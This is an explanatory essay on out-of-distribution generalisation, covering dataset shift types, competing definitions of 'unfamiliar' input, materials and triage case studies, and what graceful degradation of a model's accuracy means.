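# Does built-in structure make AI decisions reliable on unfamiliar inputs? Out-of-distribution claims and the evidence they need

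## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning systems get their behaviour from examples. A network that reads chest X-rays has tuned its internal numbers on past X-rays, and its developers hope it will also do well on next year's, from other hospitals and scanners. It often does worse. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, which found that 81% lost accuracy on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 on the area under the curve, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

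One popular remedy is to build something known about the problem into the system, so that it doesn't have to learn everything from examples. Designers who do this often claim that because the system has structure S, it will behave sensibly on inputs unlike its training data. Building in structure is common enough that *Sci-Reasoning* (2026), a dataset of innovation patterns in AI research, has an entry for it, "inject structural inductive bias", with a share of 5.7%. (An inductive bias is an assumption that a learning system carries before it sees any data.) In AI safety, *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to design an agent's priors so that the agent cannot represent unsafe beliefs.

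Careful versions of the claim are conditional. According to *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a built-in assumption improves generalisation, and sometimes provides exact guarantees that no amount of data could supply, when the assumption matches the mathematics of the problem. Most of the dispute is about when that condition holds.

### Structured decision systems

A structured decision system chooses its outputs or actions through a form that its designers imposed. In *The Structure Gap*, Patel and Soltanalian (2026) call a method structure-aware if it can use the valid structure (a symmetry, a graph, a physical law, a solver) at design time or while running. A structure-agnostic learner gets only input-output pairs, and nothing in its architecture or training rule enforces the structure. Many neural networks are structure-aware by this definition, including convolutional image networks.

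Some short examples:

- **Geometric.** The system places its inputs on a manifold, a smooth surface (usually of low dimension) inside a space of higher dimension, and decides by position or distance along it. A controller that treats a robot's joint angle as a point on a circle has 359° and 1° as neighbours; one that treats it as a plain number does not. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes the field that designs networks for such curved spaces and for graphs.
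- **Symmetric.** A molecule is the same molecule whichever atom the data file lists first. A network can have this fact in its architecture, through equivariance: transforming the input transforms the output in a matching, known way.
- **Causal.** A diagnostic system contains a graph in which disease and scanner both affect the image, and its designers use the graph to separate the two influences.
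- **Modular.** Separate parts do separate jobs, and the system recombines them. The argument in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) is that reusable sub-routines let a model solve harder problems by composing familiar blocks in new ways. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of agents that learn from reward, treats structure in general as a matter of decomposition.

Built-in structure can help a great deal. Patel and Soltanalian trained networks to decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph, using 16,384 graphs of 8 nodes each, then tested them on graphs of up to 24 nodes. A fully connected network fell from 97.8% accuracy to 73.1%. A graph network, which passes messages along the edges and reuses the same weights at every node, fell from 99.97% to 95.5% with less than a quarter of the parameters. Breadth-first search, the textbook algorithm, made no errors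 at any size. The comparison is deliberately lopsided because the fully connected network represents a lack of structure, not the best available alternative. All the graphs also came from one random generator. Still, results like these make the general claim attractive.

### What a held-out test measures

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples came from. Ordinary generalisation means doing well on new samples from that distribution. Developers check it by training the model on a random part of their data and scoring it on the rest.

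Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, and the score estimates how the model will do on more of the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. Write $P$ for that distribution, $Q$ for the one in deployment, $R$ for expected loss and $\hat R_P$ for the loss on the training sample. Then for any model $f$

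$$R_Q(f) = \hat R_P(f) + \big[R_P(f) - \hat R_P(f)\big] + \big[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big].$$

The middle term is the ordinary generalisation gap. Classical theory bounds it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, and a held-out test gives a direct estimate of $R_P$. The last term is the change in risk caused by the shift from $P$ to $Q$. A bigger random test set makes the estimate of $R_P$ more precise but gives no information about the last term.

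D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found that models that tie on a held-out test may still perform differently in deployment. They retrained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only choices such as the random seed. The resulting models had equivalent held-out scores but diverged on stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe one specific behaviour. The reasoning applies to newer models too, because a selection procedure that uses only held-out scores can't choose between models whose scores are equivalent. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that a high score under shift can also be an accident, so it doesn't establish that a model is reliable either.

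The kind of data researchers hold out therefore matters more than the amount. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses a benchmark with two splits. The first holds out new instances of tasks that appear in training, so it tests only ordinary generalisation. The second goes further by holding out whole tasks.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

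Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a distribution that differs from the training distribution. It is harder to decide whether a single input is OOD. The term also doesn't specify what changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for an agent acting in an environment, the change could be in the starting state, the observations, the dynamics, the reward, or several of these.

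Prediction problems have a simpler vocabulary, but it isn't standardized. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found six names in use for the general phenomenon of dataset shift. Emergency triage can illustrate its three main kinds. Let the input $x$ be a patient's complaint, vital signs and age, and let the label $y$ be whether the patient needs urgent care.

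In *covariate shift*, the inputs change in frequency or kind, but the correct answer for each input stays the same, so $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, a large care home opens nearby and the department sees many more ninety-year-olds. A ninety-year-old with a given set of signs needs the same care as before, but the model was trained on few such patients.

In *label shift*, the answers change in frequency, but the patients behind each answer look as they did before. $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10% of arrivals are urgent, and that 60% of urgent patients and 10% of the others have a fast pulse. A patient with a fast pulse then has a 40% chance of being urgent. Now a walk-in clinic opens next door and draws away more than half of the non-urgent patients, whatever their symptoms, so that 20% of arrivals are urgent.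 A fast pulse is as common within each group as before, but a patient who has one now has a 60% chance of being urgent, so a model that still outputs 40% is wrong.

*Concept shift* occurs when the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, doctors might normally wait when a patient has a mild fever and a cough, but after a new virus arrives, those symptoms become a reason to isolate the patient at once. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* notes that a change in hospital procedure can also cause concept shift, because similar patients then get different outcomes.

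These categories are harder to separate in practice. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs cause the label, which excludes medical diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. Triage involves both directions, since illness causes the symptoms and a rulebook then turns the symptoms into an urgency level. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes that covariate shift also include changes in the relation between input and outcome. The strict sense seems worth keeping, since under the loose one "robust to covariate shift" could mean robust to almost any change.

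Real events also combine kinds of shift. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that COVID-19 changed what a fever indicated about bacterial sepsis at one US hospital, which is concept shift. True sepsis cases also fell, which is a change in label frequency, yet daily sepsis alerts rose 43% and the hospital had to retire the algorithm.

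The kind of shift determines which remedies can work. Methods that correct for a new scanner fail when the prevalence of the disease changes, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns. No method works against unrestricted change. In an extreme example from the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, the photographs of cats and dogs stay the same but every correct label flips. Nothing in the inputs reveals the change, so no classifier, structured or otherwise, can respond to it. A claim of OOD reliability therefore has a definite meaning only if it specifies the shift and what stays fixed under it. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which makes an OOD case for a structured additive model, does this by assuming that whether a case enters the sample may depend on its inputs but not on its output. The paper adds that this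 assumption is not enough by itself.

### How much the claim promises

"Behaves sensibly" can mean that performance stays the same, that it falls gradually, or that the system detects unfamiliar input and abstains, handing the decision to a person or a safe default. People conflate these meanings, but evidence for one often doesn't support another.

To show that performance stays the same, a developer has to choose a measure and a tolerable loss in advance, because the result can depend on the measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on six years of triage data from a hospital in Western Australia, after training it on data from the previous two years. The model's ability to rank patients by risk of admission held up, with an area under the curve of 0.860 at first and 0.875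 on average afterwards. But the average daily error in its forecast of how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 beds to 7.4, a decline that the ranking score alone would not have revealed. The early figures come from the development period, so they probably overstate how well the model did at first.

Showing that performance declines gradually requires measurements at several amounts of shift, including amounts large enough to reveal any sudden collapse. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a network with a strong structural prior for graph problems was perfect on problems up to 1.6 times the training range and then collapsed. A network with the same basic recipe but a weaker prior, tested on Boolean logic, was less exact but still scored above 90% at 1.75 times the range. If testing had stopped at 1.5 times the range, the graph network would have ranked first. The paper suggests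 a general trade-off between precise and robust extrapolation. This is plausible, but the networks were tested on different tasks, which may account for part of the difference.

Testing abstention requires inputs that the system should refuse. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a suitable pair of test sets for a classifier that sorts documents into sixteen categories. One contains documents from a new source that still belong to those categories, so the classifier should label them. Documents in the other set belong to none of the categories, so any label is wrong. Both sets are necessary because a system that refused everything would score perfectly on the second. Even high accuracy under shift does not show whether the system would flag the cases it gets wrong.

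### The argument in five premises

Designers usually present the step from structure to reliability as a single inference. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. The new inputs share the structure S.
2. The model has learned S, or has it by construction.
3. What the model has learned of S still holds outside the training data.
4. The right decision depends on S in the way the model's design presupposes.
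5. Small errors in the output have small consequences.

If all five premises are true, decisions should stay sound on the new inputs, or at worst get gradually worse. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be 59%. The premises also don't ensure that a system abstains when one of them fails. A system could satisfy premises 2 to 5 and still give a confident answer to the first patient for whom premise 1 fails, unless it has a separate way to detect the failure.

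Premise 1 is about the world, so nobody can verify it by inspecting the model, and it is easy to assume without noticing. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports small policy disagreement in "out-of-geometry" tests of a geometric decision system. The test geometries were new, but all of them satisfied the theory's structural assumptions. The tests are a fair check of whether the results hold for other geometries that satisfy those assumptions. They assume premise 1, so they provide no evidence about inputs that lack the structure.

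Premise 2 depends on what "learned" means. *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (2026) compares planning agents that learned the same relation between situations in different ways. In one, distances inside the model directly followed the relation. In another, a separate decoder could recover the relation from the model's internal state with a correlation of 0.91. On a grid-navigation task under shift, the first agent succeeded 79.8% of the time and the second 51.4%. Across six tasks, the gap was 26 points under shift and 9 on familiar inputs. So finding the structure inside a network with a probe doesn't show that the network's decisions depend on it. But the decoder check pooled familiar and shifted cases, so it's also possible that the second agent's representation of the relation got worse under shift, which would be a failure of premise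 3.

Building the structure in is the best answer to premises 2 and 3 together. Patel and Soltanalian contrast it with data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. Rotated copies of a photograph teach a network about the angles in those copies, whereas an architecture with exact rotation symmetry covers every angle, including those missing from the training data.

Premise 4 can fail even then. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), confining a network's internal representations to a sphere did not produce generalisation on the task of composing permutations of five objects. The paper's explanation is that the sphere doesn't match the symmetry of that task, in which the order of composition matters. A correct structure may also leave some outputs undetermined. Patel and Soltanalian prove that two models with the same exact symmetry can agree on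 every training example and disagree on an unseen orbit (a set of inputs that the symmetry turns into one another). For example, rotation symmetry guarantees that a tilted dog gets the same label as an upright one, but it doesn't determine what label a horse should get.

Premise 5 concerns what happens after the model produces its output, where architecture has little influence. Triage turns a continuous score into a queue, so an error of 0.02 can be harmless for most patients but move one patient from being seen now to being seen in three hours. Small errors can also accumulate. The hospital that Williams and colleagues studied had about 208 arrivals a day over the test period, so an error of 7.4 beds comes to less than four percentage points per patient. Nobody would notice an error that small in a single prediction, but enough of the errors were in the same direction to make the bed count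 wrong by about seven.

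## When an input counts as out-of-distribution

A claim that a deployed system handles unfamiliar inputs means little without a definition of "unfamiliar". Researchers use at least four definitions, and the same input can count as unfamiliar under one but not another.

### Four definitions and one patient

A hypothetical triage model learned from a hospital with a maternity ward and an adult emergency department. Its training data contain newborns, with pulses from 100 to 180 beats a minute, and adults, with pulses from 50 to 130. Then a six-year-old arrives with a pulse of 100, which is normal at that age.

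The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. On a flat chart, a rubber band stretched around the points traces its edge. If the training data contain newborns and adults but no children, and we plot age against pulse, a typical child lies between the two groups, inside the band. The hull definition therefore counts the child as in-distribution.

The *support* of the training distribution is the region where it can produce examples. The six-year-old is outside the support if the hospital turned every child away, but inside it if the hospital admitted a few children and none happened to get into the sample. The training data would be identical either way, so nobody can tell from the data which case is true.

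By the *density* definition, an input is OOD if the training distribution rarely produces anything near it. The child probably counts as OOD here, but somebody has to choose the threshold, and density also depends on the units. If $u = g(x)$ is a smooth, invertible rescaling of a measurement $x$, then

$$p_U(u) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|},$$

so replacing pulse with its logarithm can change which of two patients counts as more unusual.

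The last definition uses distance in the model's *representation*, the numbers a network computes from an input on the way to its output. One triage model might convert pulse into "how fast for this age" and place the child near healthy adults. Another might ignore age and place the child near adults with a pulse of 100, some of whom are unwell. Both models place the child close to training examples, but only the first placement is justified. Closeness in a representation can mean that the model has kept the relevant information about an input or discarded it.

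### The convex hull in high dimension

The hull gives a doubtful answer even with two measurements. With many measurements it becomes useless, because almost every new input falls outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as falling inside the hull of the training data and extrapolation as falling outside it. They cite a theorem about $N$ training points that fall uniformly at random in a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lands in the hull behaves as follows:

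$$\Pr\big[x \in \mathrm{Hull}(x_1,\dots,x_N)\big] \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d. \end{cases}$$

For $d = 100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion examples, though this is only a guide because the theorem concerns the limit of large $d$. CIFAR, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images.

Natural images fill only a small part of pixel space, but this low-dimensional structure doesn't necessarily keep new images inside the training hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The amount of data needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. Learned representations didn't help much either. The team took an image network that represents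 each picture with 512 numbers, kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of them, and counted how many test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the training hull. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models are always extrapolating, in the sense that they work outside the convex hull of their training data, and that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. The second conclusion seems right, and it makes the first uninteresting. Ordinary held-out photographs fall outside the hull even though they come from the training distribution. An image outside the hull is therefore no reason for alarm, and doing well on such images is no evidence that a network will cope with a new scanner or a new hospital.

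The reply *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) points out that what falls inside the hull depends on the coordinates. If the training data contains a robot arm at 10° and 20°, and we record the angle, then an arm at 15° is inside the hull. If we record the position of the arm's tip instead, the tip at 15° is outside the hull, because the straight line between the two training positions cuts inside the circle the tip moves along. Bonnasse-Gahot also compressed the last hidden layer of several image classifiers from 128 numbers to between four and eight, which was enough to preserve their accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images fell inside the training hull.

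That result is weaker than it looks, because with so few dimensions and tens of thousands of training images, most test points would land inside the hull almost regardless of what the network had learned. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that compression can mislead. They used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. None of those corners lies in the hull of the others, but the drawings hid this and made the points look like interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding is that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did.

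Part of this dispute is about what "extrapolation" means. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) defines anything outside the hull as extrapolation, however high the dimension. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) applies the hull to whole training distributions instead. Suppose that hospitals differ only in their share of elderly patients, and that the training data comes from one hospital with 20% and another with 40%. A third hospital with 30% is then a mixture of the two, while one with 60% requires extrapolation, even if every patient there resembles someone in the training data. A designer who claims that a system "extrapolates" could mean any of these things.

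### Leaving out an element

Materials science has produced the most thorough comparison of the tasks people call OOD with the tasks that turn out to be hard for models. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested models that predict a crystal's formation energy, which is the energy change when its elements combine. For each task, they removed one group of materials from the training data and tested on that group, such as all materials containing magnesium, all materials containing any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a certain kind of symmetry. They built more than 700 such tasks from three databases, each with 76,000 to about a million entries.

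The comparison covered five models. A random forest and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, both combine many decision trees and use features that chemists designed by hand. The third, a neural network, takes a description of the electron density as input. ALIGNN is a graph network that passes messages between atoms and bonds, and LLM-Prop is a language model that takes a written description of the crystal as input.

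The models were scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In the leave-one-element-out tasks on the Materials Project database, the graph network scored above 0.95 in 85% of tasks and the boosted trees did so in 68%. On an ordinary random split, they scored 0.996 and 0.979 respectively. So for most elements, a model trained without any of the element's compounds could still make fairly accurate predictions about them.

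The models did badly mostly on nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, R² was sometimes negative, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average. The graph network systematically overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true values at 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen, so a chemist could have used them to rank candidates. Models that scored higher on the random split also did better overall on left-out elements, but not on these three, where the random forest came first or second despite its lower random-split score.

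Some of the success seems to come from built-in structure. Most of the models describe an atom by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a left-out element resembles its neighbours from the start. The language model has only a text token for each element, and it did worst in most of the leave-one-element-out tasks. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the tokens don't encode similarity between elements. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, also found that physical descriptions of elements gave better OOD performance than arbitrary codes, especially with small training sets. Built-in structure helps here by making the new element less unfamiliar, so it doesn't help with an element whose chemistry the description fails to capture.

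Li and colleagues separated two senses of OOD to find out which test materials were truly unfamiliar. A test set is *statistically* OOD if some attribute is distributed differently than in training, which was true of all their tasks. It is *representationally* OOD if its materials fall outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation. To check for the second, they projected the representations onto a plane, estimated the density of training data around each test material, and set a density cut-off.

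| Left out of training | Share of test materials inside the training region |
|---|---|
| Structures with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

R² was above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds inside the region and close to 0 for the rest. The top row matters because other researchers had presented success on structures with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models. Li and colleagues attribute that success to interpolation and say that most of their own 700 tasks also tested interpolation.

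More training data reduced error inside the training region, but outside it, more data reduced it little or increased it. When the team increased the training set for the leave-hydrogen-out task from ten thousand to a million structures, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. The journal version of *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025), in *Communications Materials*, keeps these conclusions, though its abstract describes the effects of scale as "limited or adverse".

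The method calls for caution because a two-dimensional projection can make points look more surrounded than they are, as the cube example shows, and density tracked the error on individual materials only loosely. Still, the analysis helps explain why a database update can, surprisingly, be harder for a model than an element missing from its training data. *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction* had found that models trained on the 2018 edition of the Materials Project could do severely worse on compounds added by 2021.

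Later work has mostly tried to make the tests stricter. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that splits based on overall composition or structure can leave similar local arrangements of atoms in both the training and test sets, so it groups materials by those local arrangements instead. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* shows how much strictness can matter by testing a model of molybdenum alloys on alloying elements held out one at a time. The average energy error was 77 meV per atom when the element was completely new to the model, and 20 meV per atom when the model had partial exposure to it.

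In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) raise a more awkward problem for the representation definition. They applied 15 standard OOD detectors to the representations of four graph networks, in 264 combinations of task, network and shift. The best detector had an average area under the curve of 0.531, barely better than chance. Dieng also worked on the materials study.

For easy shifts, this is roughly what the materials study would lead us to expect, since a detector can't flag a material that sits among the training materials. Error was higher on the supposedly OOD materials in only 153 of the 264 settings. Within those 153, detectors based on distance or density tended to work better where the error had grown more. But on three of the five prediction tasks, even a classifier trained on the correct OOD labels could not separate familiar from unfamiliar materials, including some with substantially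 different chemical compositions. The networks' representations had lost the difference, much as the triage model that ignores age would lose the fact that its patient is a child. By the representation definition, such materials are in-distribution, however accurate or inaccurate the predictions are.

### Density, support and distance in a tiny language

Nobody knows the true training distribution for real materials. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond the Training Distribution* by inventing a programming language so small that almost all its programs can be listed. Its about seven million programs are formulas in one variable with up to six operations, such as addition, sine or square root. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is given 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a program that reproduces them.

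Voigt and colleagues placed every program on two maps. Programs are close on the syntactic map if their code has a similar structure, and close on the semantic map if their output curves have a similar shape. This let the team change how often a kind of program appeared in training (a density shift) separately from whether it could appear at all (a support shift).

For the density shifts, they sampled the training programs in three ways. A model trained on a sample that was diverse in both structure and behaviour solved about 19% of problems at the first attempt, however the test problems were sampled. A model trained to cover the semantic map evenly solved 30.5% of test problems sampled the same way, but only about 10% of those sampled in other ways.

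For the support shifts, models were trained on programs within a certain radius of the centre of one map and tested on programs beyond it. On the semantic map, the solve rate was 13.1% on either side of that radius. On the syntactic map, it fell from 18.8% within the radius to 13.0% beyond it, a relative loss of about 30%, and the gap persisted in larger models.

The worst density shift eliminated about two thirds of the semantic model's successes, a larger loss than either support shift caused, so the results don't fit neatly with the idea that density shifts are manageable and support shifts are not. Leaving the support was harmless on one map and harmful on the other, so a claim that an input is "outside the support" is incomplete unless it names the map. For a designer, the more practical lesson might be that the transformer could produce unfamiliar behaviour from familiar pieces of code,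 but had trouble when the code itself needed an unfamiliar structure.

Distance to the nearest training example helped explain the successes. Under a density shift away from the training sample, the problems the models solved were on average closer to the training data than those they failed. On the diverse test set, where everything was close to some training program, there was almost no such difference. Voigt and colleagues conjecture that the high scores of commercial models on coding benchmarks may also reflect closeness to enormous training sets. But their own models had at most eight layers and answered without intermediate reasoning, which commercial systems now use routinely.

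### Models with undisclosed training data

Outsiders usually can't check that conjecture, because most developers of large models don't publish their training data. Without the data, they can't compute its hull, support or density. Someone with access to the model's weights can examine its representation, but still doesn't know where the training examples lie in it. Choosing a rare input doesn't solve the problem either, because a corpus that covers much of the internet may well contain it.

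*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It counts an object in a picture as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the object is peripheral to the scene or has an unusual form, on the theory that such objects get little attention in training. To find examples, the researchers used two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well a picture matches a label. An object became a candidate if its correct label scored low or a wrong label scored higher. People then checked the candidates. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, and the "hard" ones are those that both scoring models flagged. Most of the ten systems tested were 20 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the hard items than on ordinary ones.

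Lin and colleagues support the OOD label with a statistical argument in three steps:

1. They built a companion set from training images by the same rules and estimated how much of it matched the training corpora of open models. For 49 of 50 models, the upper 95% confidence bound on the overlap was no more than 5%. They infer that at least about 89% of comparable models would pass the same test.
2. They compared the companion set with the benchmark, using a measure of the distance between distributions. The two differed by less than random halves of the companion set often differ from each other, so the authors carry the conclusion over to the benchmark.
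3. For closed models they had no corpora to examine, so they used behaviour. Accuracy fell on the benchmark items, by amounts within the range they had seen in open models, and they treat this as the same OOD signature.

The second step is reasonable, though it only transfers whatever the first step established. The first step has two weak points. Open models often share training data, so 50 models don't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence. Low overlap also doesn't establish that an input is OOD, because a new photograph of an ordinary kitchen might match few training pairs and still come from the training distribution. The test is informative only if ordinary items overlap far more under the same matching rule.

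The third step is the weakest, because something other than unfamiliarity could explain the drop. For example, a fork half hidden at the edge of a kitchen photo is hard to spot, even though such images are very common. The selection procedure makes this problem worse, because it picks items that are already difficult for two image-text models and then tests other image-text models on them. OODBench does show that current models miss peripheral and oddly shaped objects, which matters for uses such as driving, but it doesn't establish whether they miss them because the objects are OOD.

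### Is a drop in performance evidence?

Defining OOD by a drop in performance would be circular. It would make "models do worse on OOD inputs" true by definition. Any claim that a structured system stays accurate on OOD inputs would also be false by definition, because inputs the system handled well would no longer count as OOD. The 111 settings in *MOOD* where error did not rise would drop out of the benchmark, so they could not count in the models' favor.

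A drop in performance can still be legitimate evidence that inputs are out-of-distribution if there is an independent reason to rule out plain difficulty. The leave-oxygen-out result of Li and colleagues meets this condition. Their graph network failed on oxygen compounds when it had no examples to learn from, but it scored 0.996 on a random split of the Materials Project. Oxygen compounds make up a large part of that database, so the network could hardly have scored that well if they were inherently hard to predict. The equivalent check for OODBench would be to train a model on many peripheral and misshapen objects and see whether the gap closes. If it didn't, difficulty would be the better explanation.

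The representation definition creates a related problem for comparisons between structured and unstructured systems. Suppose both learn from upright photos and then have to label rotated ones. A network whose output is exactly unchanged by rotation can represent a rotated photo the same way as the upright version, so the photo is familiar by that network's measure. In the unstructured network's representation, it may be far from all the training photos. If we used each network's own representation to define OOD inputs, the structured network would get no credit for its built-in handling of rotation. The comparison works only if the criterion for OOD is independent of both networks, as the photo's angle is here.

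## What graceful degradation means

Once a criterion outside the model has fixed which inputs count as unfamiliar, someone still has to decide how the model should behave on them. Designers who can't promise unchanged performance often promise graceful degradation instead. The term comes from fault-tolerant computing, where it had a more exact meaning than it does in machine learning.

### From failed components to unfamiliar data

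A fault-tolerant system works correctly as long as failures stay within an assumed limit. A storage service with three copies of each file can survive the loss of any two. Past its limit, a system might stop or return nonsense. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed that designers write down in advance what a program may do when its environment gets worse. Their "relaxation lattice" is an ordered family of specifications, each tied to a set of constraints. While the program can satisfy the strongest set, it has to meet its preferred specification. When it can satisfy only a weaker set, a looser specification applies, which permits some behaviour the designers don't want but will tolerate. For example, a program that should take the oldest item from a queue may take the oldest unlocked item if another process has locked the first one.

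*Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) points out that any system that hasn't shut down completely could be said to degrade gracefully. The paper requires the degraded system to give meaningful answers, and it measures the loss. Its storage system keeps old versions of every file, so it can present an earlier state when it can't reach the newest version of a file. The *degradation degree* is the number of past commands that this earlier state doesn't reflect.

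In their example, the system has executed five commands and then loses one file version. If it may only present a state that existed at some moment, it has to leave out four of the five commands. If it may reorder commands that don't affect each other, it leaves out three, and if it may also undo commands, only two. The looser rules preserve more recent work but can combine versions that never existed together and might not be compatible. So even here, "more graceful" has no single meaning, because a designer has to choose between preserving more work and having stronger guarantees about what is left.

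In *Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory*, a construction degrades gracefully if, when too many of its components fail, the whole fails only in the ways that its components do. This is a demanding standard for a modular AI system. A camera module might fail by reporting nothing, and a planner that treats the missing report as a clear road would then take a wrong action, which is a different kind of failure.

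In *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, a survey centred on computer vision, Dymond (2021) applies the idea to machine learning and defines graceful degradation as optimising the drop in performance as a model processes data further from its training distribution. This definition keeps the idea of an amount of loss but not the advance list of tolerated behaviours. The problem is also harder in this setting, because other parts of a computer system can often detect that a disk has crashed, whereas an image classifier that receives an unfamiliar picture returns a label and a confidence score as usual. Dymond therefore sees confident errors as the main danger.

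Dymond divides the remedies into passive and active ones. With a passive approach, the deployed model handles unfamiliar inputs without further help. A drone that surveys disaster areas could report its uncertainty to its operator, use a description to recognise a type of vehicle it has never seen, or give a coarser answer, such as reporting that land is flooded without identifying the type of land. The coarser answer is close to what Herlihy and Wing meant, because the designers chose this weaker result beforehand. With an active approach, the model changes because an operator labels the puzzling cases or engineers retrain it for the new conditions. Active approaches can restore full function, but they need maintenance and make deployed software harder to verify. Most also require the designers to know roughly what new conditions to expect.

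Built-in structure is a passive remedy in this scheme. If a structured system also retrains after deployment, its later success is partly due to the new data, so a test of the structure has to separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the new data.

### The degradation curve

A degradation curve plots performance against a measured amount of shift. Write $m(s)$ for accuracy at shift $s$, with $s=0$ for familiar inputs. People who call a system graceful could mean any of four properties:

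- **High level.** $m(s)$ is high over the range of shifts that matters.
- **Shallow slope.** The average loss per unit of shift, $[m(0)-m(s)]/s$, is small.
- **No cliff.** No small increase in shift causes a large loss.
- **Timely warning.** The system signals trouble early enough for someone to act before the errors become intolerable.

The fourth doesn't appear on the curve, so testers must record it separately. The invented systems below make yes-or-no decisions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. An average accuracy of at least 80% counts as a high level, an average loss of at most 3 points per step as a shallow slope, and a loss of more than 8 points in one step as a cliff. Under these definitions, each system has exactly one of the properties.

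| System | Accuracy (%) at shift 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Alarm | Its one property |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 99, 99, 98, 97, 70 | none | high level |
| X | 62, 62, 62, 62, 52 | none | shallow slope |
| Y | 80, 74, 68, 62, 56 | none | no cliff |
| Z | 75, 74, 73, 55, 51 | at shift 2 | timely warning |

W has the worst cliff of the four systems, but it is still more accurate than the others at every shift, including those past the cliff. A cliff is therefore a reason to find out where the drop occurs, and perhaps to add an alarm, but it isn't enough to make another system preferable. X has both a shallow slope and a cliff because it starts so close to chance that it can lose most of its advantage over chance in one step without losing many points.

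The slope and cliffs of a curve also depend on the scale of the horizontal axis. If accuracy falls steadily with the logarithm of the noise in an image, the same results plotted against the noise itself show a steep initial drop and then a long flat stretch. Changing the scale can make a curve look more graceful, but it can't change which of two systems is more accurate on a given test set.

### Losing less and being better

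The size of a drop in accuracy can mislead. Suppose guessing gets 50%, and under some shift system A falls from 95% to 85% while system B falls from 62% to 60%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 2 |
| Share of its margin over chance that it keeps | 35 of 45 points, or 78% | 10 of 12 points, or 83% |
| Growth in errors | from 5% to 15%, or threefold | from 38% to 40%, or about 5% |
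| Accuracy under the shift | 85% | 60% |

B does better on the first three comparisons, including the one that corrects for chance, but A is more accurate both before and after the shift. B might conceivably overtake A under a larger shift. If accuracy kept falling linearly for both, they would meet at about four times the tested shift, where their accuracy would be about 54%, too low for either to be much use.

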